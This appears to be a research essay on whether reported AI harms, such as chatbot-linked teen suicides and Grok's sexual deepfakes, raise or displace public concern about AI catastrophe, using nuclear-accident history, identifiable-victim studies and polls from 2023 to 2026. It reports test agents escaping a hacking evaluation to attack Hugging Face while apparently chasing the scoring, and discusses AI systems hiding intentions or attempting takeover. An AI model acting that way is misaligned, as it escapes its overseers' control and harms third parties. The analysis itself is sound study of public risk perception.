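Three Mile Island is a better test of the idea of signal events because it caused great alarm without killing anyone. One of the plant's reactors partly melted down in March 1979, and people living nearby had to leave. Kasperson and colleagues describe how the accident led to stricter regulation, more opposition and huge costs for nuclear power around the world.

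The Three Mile Island accident had a more modest immediate effect on public opinion. Supporters of nuclear power in the United States had once outnumbered opponents by three to one, but the ratio had already fallen to two to one in a Harris poll in October 1978, before the accident. Opposition grew after the accident, but supporters still outnumbered opponents, according to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review from the time. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a poll in which 42% of Americans said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and another 42% said it had not affected their opinion. Only 23% wanted to close every nuclear plant.

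The abstract of the Resources review, which covered more than 40 polls, reports that most Americans thought a reactor accident was likely but still believed the safety problems could be solved. People could react to chatbot-linked deaths the same way, expecting more of them but also expecting companies to fix the fault.

People in other countries generalised from the accident. In Canada, 81% thought a similar one could happen there, according to *The Accident Heard Around the World* in Resources, although the accident's effect on support for nuclear power varied considerably between countries. But neither measure captures how likely people thought a much worse disaster was, such as one that killed thousands, because the first concerns a similar accident and the second concerns policy.

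Accounts disagree about how Three Mile Island and Chernobyl changed American opinion of nuclear power. According to the American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Three Mile Island left Americans ambivalent, and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 turned a large majority against nuclear power. Rosa, a Washington State University researcher who analysed 26 years of polls, concluded that Chernobyl had little effect. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, he found that opinion was fairly evenly divided after Three Mile Island and that opposition to new plants grew strongly in the early 1980s. Gallup links the rise in opposition to local plants between 1976 and 1986 to both accidents, but two polls ten years apart can't separate their effects. Rosa warned that the answer depends largely on how pollsters word the question.

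Much of the change he found coincided with the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe. If the buildup caused the change, fear of a catastrophe (nuclear war) made people more hostile to an everyday technology. That would be the reverse of the effect proposed for AI, in which present-day harms make catastrophe easier to believe. It would resemble the small rises in concern about immediate risks that Hoes and Gilardi found after people read about extinction.

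### The Seismic Foundation's message test

If present-day harms make people more concerned about catastrophe, campaigners can raise that concern by talking about subjects that already interest people. The message test that Trippenbach and three colleagues ran in October 2025 might seem to support this strategy. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, one at the agency Blue State and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their paper recommends a way to build a public movement for AI regulation.

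The six themes were jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, with three messages on each. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. In a MaxDiff test like this one, a score of zero means people chose a message as best about as often as they chose it as worst.

Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Scores varied least among the three messages about children, so their exact wording seems to have mattered little. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while people tended to pick messages on the other three themes as least compelling. Existential risk came last overall and ranked worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

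An attack with weapons of mass destruction could be a catastrophe by most definitions, yet messages about it beat those about inequality and mental health, so the result doesn't simply favor present-day harms over catastrophe. One unpopular message, in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had left them unsure what was real, also pulled down the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero. With only three messages per theme, one badly chosen sentence can change the ranking, and this may also have lowered the score for existential risk.

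Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail partly because people underestimate exponential growth, so they don't see how quickly AI could improve, and partly because people find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations seem more plausible than their suggestion that people avoid reminders of death. A teenager's suicide is also a reminder of death, and by the researchers' own account the public took great interest in such cases. They acknowledge that no direct experiments confirm any of these explanations for AI.

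The test measured which messages people found most compelling, so it doesn't show whether a message about children raises concern about catastrophe. A mother could choose the messages about children every time and still think extinction is nonsense. The results would look the same even if reading about children had reduced people's concern about extinction. To test for an effect on concern, researchers could show each person one of the same messages, chosen at random, and then ask how likely a catastrophe is.

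It is also unclear whether the winning messages would make people act. The paper says in one place that the test identifies the most compelling message, and in another that it finds what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In its focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Searches after reports of suicides

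The paper's search data are more relevant to the question. Trippenbach and colleagues compared Google searches worldwide from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" peaked in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, after news of the deaths of a Belgian man and two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until they rose in August 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose that month, though by less than in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement.

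Trippenbach and colleagues treat the August rise in searches for extinction as a by-product of the suicide stories, and they count this against campaigning on extinction. But the rise is what one would expect if reading about a suicide led some people to look up extinction.

Still, this is thin evidence. Google Trends gives totals, so different people may have searched for "AI extinction" and "AI suicide", and other AI news may have prompted some of the searches. Google Trends also scales its figures to the highest point on the chart, so "near zero" may only mean few searches compared with that peak. The two earlier deaths brought no comparable rise in searches for regulation. People may also search out of curiosity rather than worry.

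Trippenbach and colleagues propose that public anger about suicides could lead lawmakers to require safety tests before release, independent audits, company liability and protection for whistleblowers. The same rules could then help with more dangerous systems, even if nobody changed their mind about extinction. They describe this as plausible but not automatic, because lawmakers might stop at parental controls or age limits. Such measures could calm the public without reducing the risk of catastrophe, as Weber's single-action bias would predict.

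### Warning shots

People who work on AI safety use the term "warning shot" for a smaller accident that prompts action against a larger one. Many of them expect governments to do little about catastrophic risk until an AI system causes a disaster comparable to Chernobyl, and some hope for one.

According to a theory put forward in 2026, governments don't need such a disaster before they act. The reasoning is that with most technologies, politicians could wait for an accident because their own lives weren't in danger, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. Once they understand this, they should treat the risk as seriously as a possible war. Governments seem to have understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. Job losses or less harmful incidents, such as the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, might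 create the political will to act.

The nuclear precedent is not very encouraging. Governments that understood the bomb before 1945 tried to build it, and after the war the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how to carry out the disarmament that both said they wanted. Critics also object that most people's beliefs about such risks are emotional, so an argument is unlikely to change them. Some think a realistic film or story could have the same effect as a real disaster.

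Others doubt that a useful warning shot will come. An AI system that tried to take over and failed would have to be capable enough to frighten people but not capable enough to succeed, and there may be few such systems. This is less of an obstacle for smaller failures, because AI systems could embezzle money or threaten their users well before they could take over a country. But developers would probably correct the failures they noticed, which might leave only systems that hide their intentions and wait. By then the public could have concluded that the problem was under control.

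People may also explain a warning shot away. COVID-19 killed millions, but it probably didn't persuade most sceptics that a pandemic could end humanity. After an AI accident, some people might call the danger exaggerated, while others might see only the problem they already cared about, such as children's safety or jobs.

After Three Mile Island, regulators tightened the rules even though most of the public thought the safety problems were solvable. So an accident may change policy without convincing most people that a catastrophe is coming. But the new policy may not make anyone safer. According to Kasperson and colleagues, operators around the world began shutting down and restarting reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

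A warning shot can also make people hurry to build the technology. Americans knew about Soviet bombs and missiles in the 1950s but were not greatly alarmed until the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. Congress then spent heavily on science and education, and the United States raced to catch up. An accident with a powerful AI system, especially a foreign one, could likewise convince people that such systems are dangerous and that their own country needs to build a better one first.

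## Whether a named victim changes how people see an abstract risk

Many of the AI harms that have drawn the most public attention involve a single, named victim. Psychologists call the reported tendency to give or care more when harm falls on a particular person than on a statistical group the identifiable victim effect. If the effect is strong, one chatbot-linked death could move readers more than any estimate of the probability of extinction, without changing their view of extinction.

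### Why a name might matter

In 1987 the public sent more than $700,000 to the family of Jessica McClure, an 18-month-old girl who spent 58 hours trapped in a well in Texas. The same money could have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care, but it is hard to raise money for that. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, pointed out that victims like her differ from statistical ones in at least four ways. We know more about them, so they are more vivid. They will almost certainly die without help, whereas statistical deaths are only probable. They make up the whole group at risk, as 120 people killed in a plane crash do if the group is everyone on board rather than the millions who fly. And we decide whether to help them after something has gone wrong, when it is easier to blame somebody.

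Jenni and Loewenstein wrote a pair of scenarios for each of the four differences and showed them to 127 people, mostly students. Of these, 86 rated how much attention each scenario deserved, without knowing which scenarios formed a pair. The table shows how many rated the scenario with the proposed cause higher than, lower than, or equal to the other scenario in its pair.

| Proposed cause | Scenario with the cause | Scenario without it | Higher | Lower | Equal |
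|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | A young secretary, hurt on her way to see her parents | An undescribed crash victim | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Certainty | Ten certain deaths from contaminated yogurt | About ten expected deaths | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Share of the group at risk | 25 of the 25 deaths at one road junction | 25 of 50,000 road deaths | 44 | 13 | 29 |
| Timing | Someone already exposed to a pesticide | Someone about to be exposed | 12 | 24 | 50 |

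Certainty and the share of the group at risk had the predicted effect. When another 41 people compared the scenarios side by side, only the share still had an effect. Vividness made no detectable difference, but it was tested with one sentence about a secretary, which is a poor substitute for weeks of news coverage.

If concern depends on the share of a group at risk, extinction should alarm people more than almost anything else, because it would kill all eight billion of them. One death among the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots should cause little concern, unless readers think of the victim as a group of one. Jenni and Loewenstein acknowledge that the size of the group often depends on framing. The chatbot death is also certain, because it has already happened. So people might care more about present-day harms because they are certain, even when the victims have no names.

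Donors who see a victim's name or photograph may be responding to what it tells them about the victim, such as her age. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) avoids this problem with two experiments in which donors learned nothing about who would receive their money. In the first, students received $10 each and half of them lost it in a draw. The others could share their money with one of the losers, whom they picked by drawing a number. Those who drew the number before deciding how much to share gave $3.42 on average, while those who drew it afterwards gave $2.12.

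In the second experiment, 234 people in Pittsburgh could give some of the $5 they had just earned to the charity Habitat for Humanity, which was building a house for a poor family. They never learned which family it was, but they gave $2.93 on average if the charity had already chosen the family from a list and $2.33 if it had yet to choose.

The victims of a future catastrophe are undetermined in the same way, since we can't say who would die or when. Readers may find it hard to sympathise with them, even though extinction would kill the readers themselves or their descendants. But donors in these experiments were helping the victims, and neither experiment tested whether sympathy for a victim changes what people believe about a different danger.

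### A named child next to the statistics

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, came closer to testing this. They paid people on a university campus $5 for an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter from Save the Children asking for a donation. One version gave statistics about hunger affecting millions of people in several African countries. Another showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger.

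In their third study, with 159 people, they added a version that combined Rokia's story with the statistics. People who read only the statistics gave $1.14 on average, and people who read only about Rokia gave $2.38. Those who read both gave $1.43, significantly less than for Rokia alone and not significantly more than for the statistics alone.

The letter that combined Rokia's story with statistics about millions of others asked for money only for Rokia. The experiment therefore shows that the statistics reduced donations to one child, but it doesn't show whether her story made people care more about the millions. An equivalent for AI would be an article that describes a teenager's death and then quotes estimates of the probability of extinction. The experiment suggests that the estimates might make readers care less about the teenager, but leaves open whether the teenager's story would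 make them care more about extinction.

Small and colleagues think deliberation weakens sympathy. In their first study, a short lesson about the identifiable victim effect cut the average gift to Rokia from $2.83 to $1.36, while the average gift in response to statistics barely changed ($1.17 without the lesson, $1.26 with it). In their fourth study, people who had just done arithmetic gave Rokia less than people who had just described their feelings. The statistics in the third study may also have made $5 seem too little to make a difference.

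If deliberation weakens people's reaction to a named victim, an AI survey could weaken the reaction it is meant to measure. A respondent who has just read about a teenager's death has to start calculating when asked to estimate the probability of human extinction.

In the first study, donations differed between the letters, but people's ratings of how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt did not differ significantly. A poll that asked only how worried people were could therefore miss an effect that a request for money or a signature would reveal.

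### How the effect has held up

Later research has found a much smaller identifiable victim effect than the Rokia studies did. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and how much people helped. Donations in the first Rokia study varied by about $2 around their average. At that spread, a correlation of 0.05 means a difference of about 20 cents. In the third Rokia study, people who were shown Rokia gave $1.24 more than people who were shown statistics. The largest experiment in the meta-analysis, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

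Even a correlation of 0.05 may be too high. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same results and found moderate evidence of publication bias, which arises when experiments that find an effect are more likely to be published. After correcting for this bias, they estimated the correlation at 0.002, which corresponds to a difference of less than a cent. They calculated that the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

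They also ran a preregistered replication of the Rokia research and found no support for the effect. According to a database of replications, whether the victim was identifiable explained 0.0% of the variation in donations, with a 95% confidence interval reaching 0.3%. In the original third study, the type of letter explained about 7%.

Other well-known results have also failed to replicate. In 2005 Kogut and Ritov found that people were especially willing to help a single sick child identified by name and face. When another team repeated one of their experiments with 1,835 Americans, identifying the victims made no difference, nor did showing one child instead of eight, nor did doing both. *The elusive power of the individual victim* compared appeals about one person with appeals about many in two experiments, with 924 and 1,085 people. The first also included an appeal that paired a person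 with statistics, as the combined Rokia letter did. The experiments found no reliable advantage for the individual in emotional response, helping or support for policies. Earlier research had suggested that individual victims increase giving but reduce support for policies. If so, a campaign for AI regulation might do worse by focusing on one person.

The original idea may still be partly right. Lee and Feeley found the effect mainly in appeals for money that showed a photograph of a single poor child who bore little responsibility for the problem. Related research on "compassion fade" compares one victim with many, whether or not the victims are named. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, concluded that people tend to help less as the number of victims grows. The failed replication of Kogut and Ritov is a reason to be careful with this conclusion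 too.

When researchers made people choose between medical projects, people preferred saving fewer lives now to saving more in the future, but they did not prefer saving fewer identified lives to saving more statistical ones. That would be a problem for advocates of work on catastrophic risk, who can't overcome the preference for saving lives now by giving future victims names and faces.

By contrast, *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* found that identifiable victims raised concern about AI risk more than statistics did. However, that concern could be about chatbots, extinction or both.

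The donation experiments also differ from news about AI. Rokia was alive and $5 might have helped her, but people who read about a teenager's death can only help prevent similar deaths. The people they might save are statistical victims again. The identifiable victim effect is therefore a weak basis for predicting that chatbot-linked deaths will either amplify or crowd out concern about catastrophe. Such cases might still change minds because of what they reveal about how AI systems and companies behave.

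### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with artificial characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court that October. She alleged that the service drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship with a chatbot and lacked adequate protections for children. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. Court filings in January 2026 showed that Garcia and several other families had agreed to settle their cases, so no jury would decide whether the service contributed to Sewell's death.

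Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal response that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and attributed the harm partly to his misuse of the product. No court had decided between the two accounts by the end of 2025. Families were still bringing new claims against OpenAI in October 2026, including one over the death of Bowen Wan.

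To get from one of these deaths to an AI catastrophe, a reader would have to accept several things:

1. The chatbot contributed to the death.
2. It did so because its developers could not reliably control it, and not merely because they neglected to try.
3. Far more capable systems will have the same weakness.
4. Those systems will be in a position to kill or overpower a great many people.

The lawsuits are mostly about the first step and about negligence, and negligence is evidence against the second step. For example, the Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet nobody intervened. If that is true, the company could detect the danger but failed to act. This suggests that OpenAI was careless, and that a more careful company might have prevented the death with the same technology.

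OpenAI's explanation is better evidence for the second step. On the day the Raines sued, the company wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. Readers who had assumed that developers simply program a chatbot to follow rules would have reason to doubt that. The company's explanation may therefore be more relevant to AI catastrophe than the family's accusation, though probably far fewer people remember it.

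Readers who blame the company may want damages, age checks or a rule that chatbots end dangerous conversations, while those who blame the technology itself may want developers to prove they can control a model before they release it.

Others will blame the victim or his parents. Research on this tendency draws on just-world theory, which holds that people want to believe others get what they deserve. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, a meta-analysis of 55 results from 50 years of research, found a small tendency to think less of innocent victims when their suffering was greater or the culprit went unpunished. The tendency was stronger in studies that used more upsetting material, but those studies also tended to be older, so it is hard to say which explains the pattern. A heartbreaking report might lead some readers to look for faults in the family.

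Trippenbach and colleagues explain the public response partly through the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself. They argue that a parent can easily imagine losing a child. If so, the parent may think first about her own home. She can check her son's phone or turn on parental controls without forming a view about superintelligence.

Participants in their focus groups repeatedly brought up Setzer and Raine as examples of the worst outcomes. These examples came up in connection with children's safety, where nobody would expect extinction to be mentioned, so they don't show crowding out. They would be some evidence of it if people had been asked for the worst thing AI could ever do and had named a single death. Searches for "AI extinction" rose in the month of the Raine lawsuit, which is weak evidence that such cases amplify concern about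 catastrophe.

### Sexual deepfakes and Grok

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Some of the pictures were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Musk said anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X later said it had blocked Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing, but Reuters reporters found in early February that Grok still sometimes produced such images, even when they told it the person had not consented.

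In January the British media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over sexual images that she alleges Grok made of her. The investigations and the lawsuit do not establish that xAI broke the law. In the United States, people who share such images can also be guilty of a federal crime under the Take It Down Act of 2025, which bans knowingly publishing intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones.

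In an ordinary sexual deepfake case, the person who made the picture is obviously to blame, so the natural remedy is to punish him and remove the picture. The case is evidence about misuse, so a reader could connect it to catastrophe only by thinking of AI-assisted weapons while reading about sexual abuse.

The company was easier to blame in the Grok case because xAI had built the tool and connected it to a social network where the results could spread immediately, and its owner, Elon Musk, was famous. Small and colleagues mention earlier research in which people were angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones, and more inclined to punish them. That finding may be as fragile as the one about victims. But if it holds here, readers angry with Musk may conclude that AI would be safe with somebody else in charge. They would then have less reason to worry about catastrophe than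 readers who concluded that no company can control its models.

Reuters' finding is the part of the story most relevant to loss of control. If xAI was trying to stop Grok and couldn't, that is evidence about how hard such systems are to control, but if it wasn't trying very hard, the problem was xAI's priorities. Readers usually can't tell which is true, and reporters often can't either.

Many victims of deepfakes don't want their names in the news, so much of the public learned about the Grok images through the estimate that there were three million of them. When the deaths of Setzer and Raine were reported, by contrast, people learned their names and saw their faces. Even a poll taken after each story could not isolate the identifiable victim effect, because the harms, companies and culprits also differed.

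### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have shown people one of these cases and then measured their concern about catastrophe. It would not be difficult to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of three news reports of the same length:

- **Named victim:** a teenager dies after months of conversations with a chatbot. The report includes a name, a photograph and an interview with the mother.
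- **Statistic:** several families attribute deaths to the same chatbot. The report gives the same account of how its safeguards failed, but describes no individual.
- **Control:** a teenager dies in a road accident that has nothing to do with AI. The report is as sad as the first, so that sadness alone can't explain a difference between them.

Comparing the statistic with the control would show what people infer from the harm, and comparing the named victim with the statistic would show whether identifying someone adds anything. The named teenager should be fictional, because what participants had already heard about a real death could affect their answers. Researchers should warn participants about the subject beforehand, let them leave at any time, and tell them afterwards that the teenager was fictional.

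All participants would then rate present-day AI harms and AI catastrophe separately, on likelihood, severity and worry. They would also rank the two AI risks among other problems, such as climate change and unemployment, so that both could rise. Half should do the ranking first, in case rating the risks affects how they rank them.

Since donations to Rokia changed when reported feelings did not, the experiment should also involve real money. Participants could divide a $5 bonus between themselves, a charity that helps victims of online harm and an organisation that works on catastrophic AI risk. Some people might keep less and give more to both causes, which would be amplification in behaviour. Others might move money from the AI risk organisation to the charity, which would be crowding out.

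Researchers should vary the explanation for the victim's death. In one version, the company never installed safeguards. In another, it installed and tested them, but the chatbot stopped following them during long conversations. If only the second version raises concern about catastrophe, readers are probably inferring that AI is hard to control. Asking readers whom they blame would be less informative, because people who already worry about AI may be quicker to blame the technology.

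The main difficulty is sample size. The June experiment by Hoes and Gilardi had about 1,200 people in each group, which gave a standard error of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points would require a standard error of about 0.3 ÷ 2.8, or 0.107. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so each group would need about 1,200 × (0.15 ÷ 0.107)², or roughly 2,400 people. If the name added only 0.15 points to the effect of the statistic, each group would need about 9,400. Asking people to rate the risks a week before they read the report would reduce the number required, because researchers could subtract differences that existed beforehand. Another survey a few weeks later would show whether any change lasted.

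## What opinion polls from 2023 to 2026 show

Polls can check a simple prediction, although they can't replace that experiment because nobody controls which stories the public reads. The Grok images and the lawsuits over the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine all made news between October 2024 and January 2026. If such stories crowd out concern about catastrophe, that concern should have fallen as the stories accumulated.

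### One question over three years

Our World in Data points out that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare. The best series on AI catastrophe comes from the polling firm YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
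| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 people the question in April 2023, shortly after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development. Another YouGov (2023) poll surveyed 1,989 people in November. MarketingProfs, a marketing site, reports the low of 36%, from a sample of 1,110. The two later figures come from YouGov (2025).

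The ten-point drop between April 2023 and late 2024 is too large to be chance. It fits crowding out in that the low point came only weeks after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, but there is little sign that concern about present-day harms had risen, which crowding out also requires. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, much like the dip and recovery in YouGov's series. Gallup's question named no particular harm, so it is only a rough guide to concern about chatbots or deepfakes. Still, the results suggest that people grew calmer about AI in general, perhaps because the alarm of spring 2023 had faded.

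Concern then recovered. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026 and finds that the share concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and fell from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The overall figure also depends on moderates and people who don't place themselves. If we roughly assume that liberals and conservatives each make up about 30% of adults, their answers alone would have raised it by 5.4 points (0.3 × 19 − 0.3 × 1). Concern among everyone else would have had to fall by 13.5 points to cancel that out. So concern about extinction was probably higher in September 2026 than in 2023, after three years of stories about present-day harms.

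This counts against strong crowding out but doesn't rule out a weak version. AI also became much more capable in those years, which may have raised concern about catastrophe more than stories about chatbots lowered it. Without those stories, 70% of liberals might have been concerned about it.

### Jobs, deepfakes and misinformation

The comparable data on deepfakes cover only March to June 2025. In that period, the share of Americans who told YouGov they were very concerned about misleading deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, while concern about extinction rose from 37% to 43%. The shares very concerned about dependence on technology, loss of human creativity and less face-to-face contact also rose by five points each.

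Such uniform rises suggest that people's general mood about AI had worsened, but they could also come from chance differences in who was sampled. The same people answered all the questions, so if the June poll happened to include more worriers, every figure would rise together. YouGov puts that poll's margin of error at about 4 points, so the margin for the difference between two such polls would be about 4 × √2, or 5.7 points. The six-point rise in concern about extinction only just exceeds that. The rise in the share expecting AI to affect society negatively is more convincing because it continued through four polls, from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025.

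Concern about jobs grew later and by more. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In May 2026, 65% told CBS News (2026) that AI would decrease the number of jobs in the country.

Workers' fear for their own jobs hardly changed, at least until mid-2025. In four YouGov polls between July 2023 and June 2025, 34% or 35% of workers were concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The share who expected fewer jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. So "concern about jobs" can rise or fall over the same months, depending on whose jobs the pollster asks about.

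Concern about misinformation has been measured only in single polls, so there is no comparable trend. In February and March 2026, YouGov found that 84% of Americans were concerned about the effects of technology on misinformation, and 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. The second question didn't mention AI, so the 41% doesn't belong in the series above. We can't tell from the gap between the two figures whether one worry reduces the other.

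### Liberals and conservatives moved apart

In *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), Pew Research Center reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in both 2023 and June 2026. But the share rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, among whom concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, among whom it fell by 14 points.

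Among liberals, concern about AI in daily life in Pew's polls and concern about extinction in YouGov's both rose by almost 20 points. Concern about AI in daily life fell among conservatives, while their concern about extinction did not change. The two pollsters' groups differ, since Pew's combine party and ideology and YouGov's use ideology alone.

The crowding-out hypothesis fits neither liberals nor conservatives. Liberals became more worried about both everyday AI and extinction. Conservatives became more at ease with everyday AI, so if they had a fixed amount of worry, they should have become more worried about extinction, but they didn't. Their worry may have shifted to immigration or inflation instead, but if the hypothesis allows for that, it makes no specific prediction about AI.

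The liberals' answers are what amplification would produce. The conservatives' answers are harder to explain that way, because conservatives could read about the same suicides and deepfakes. Republicans don't seem indifferent to present-day harms either. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's poll for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 57% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats expected AI to harm children's safety online. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, majorities of both parties saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and hack secure computer systems. But only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. If present-day harms do lead people to worry about catastrophe, they seem to do so for fewer Republicans than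 Democrats.

Party loyalty could be a common cause of both concerns. President Trump wants AI companies to develop the technology quickly and has called warnings about it a "hoax". A Democrat who dislikes Trump may come to distrust AI in general, and a Republican who likes him may worry less about it. That would explain how liberals' two concerns could have risen together without either affecting the other. It doesn't explain why conservatives became less worried about AI in daily life but not about extinction.

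The size of the partisan gap depends on which level of concern is counted. The Politico poll of September 2026, conducted by the research firm Public First, asked how great a risk AI posed of destroying humanity. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% of Trump's 2024 voters and 17% of Harris's thought AI would almost certainly do so. Another 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters chose "significant" risk. Adding those who chose "moderate" risk brings the totals to 61% of Trump voters and 72% of Harris voters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a wider gap the same month, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

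### The Hugging Face attack and the September warnings

Two events in the summer and autumn of 2026 gave Americans new reasons to think about losing control of AI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

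Then, in September, a researcher at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, publicly resigned because he feared AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who stayed at the company, put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed.

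The attack is a present-day harm, but nobody died and it had no named human victim. If it raised concern about extinction, the identifiable victim effect can't be the reason. The attack is much closer to a signal event, since it did limited damage and raised an obvious question about what more capable agents might do. The September warnings were about catastrophe and were not themselves a harm. To learn whether present-day harms amplify concern about catastrophe, one would have to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the warnings.

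The polls can't do that, mainly because of their timing. Annenberg surveyed largely the same people twice in 2026, in February and March and again from 16 June to 19 July. Its second survey ended before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. The Politico poll began on 13 September, the day after Amodei published his appeal. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Most respondents in the September polls had therefore had the chance to hear about both events. The September polls also took place during a midterm election campaign in which AI was an issue.

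Asking people which event worried them wouldn't solve this. Someone who read about the attack in July may not have worried about it until an Anthropic researcher resigned. In that case, the warnings made the attack seem alarming, and neither would have had the same effect alone.

Answers to the few repeated questions that span the summer changed surprisingly little. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, 2026). In September, 53% did (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change small enough that chance could explain it.

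Opinion on the speed of AI development also seems to have changed little. In February, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). An Associated Press-NORC poll in October found that 64% thought so, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Even this comparison is rough, because Pew recorded 16% as unsure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds.

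None of these questions was about catastrophe, so concern about extinction could have jumped in September while people's expectations for their daily lives stayed the same. Quinnipiac's 73% who were concerned about a threat to human survival may reflect such a jump, or people may have been almost as concerned in March. Quinnipiac compared its daily-life question with the March result but gave no earlier figure for human survival.

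### How wording changes the answer

In the summer, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) described a poll by the magazine The Argument that asked voters how likely extinction was. Comparing it with the autumn polls shows how much the results depend on the question asked.

| Poll | When and how many | What people judged | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
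| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great a risk AI poses of destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high |

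A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably answer "unlikely" in the first poll and "very concerned" in Quinnipiac's. The 30-point gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and the 43% YouGov found in June 2025 mostly reflects different question wording rather than a rise in concern, because "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end of".

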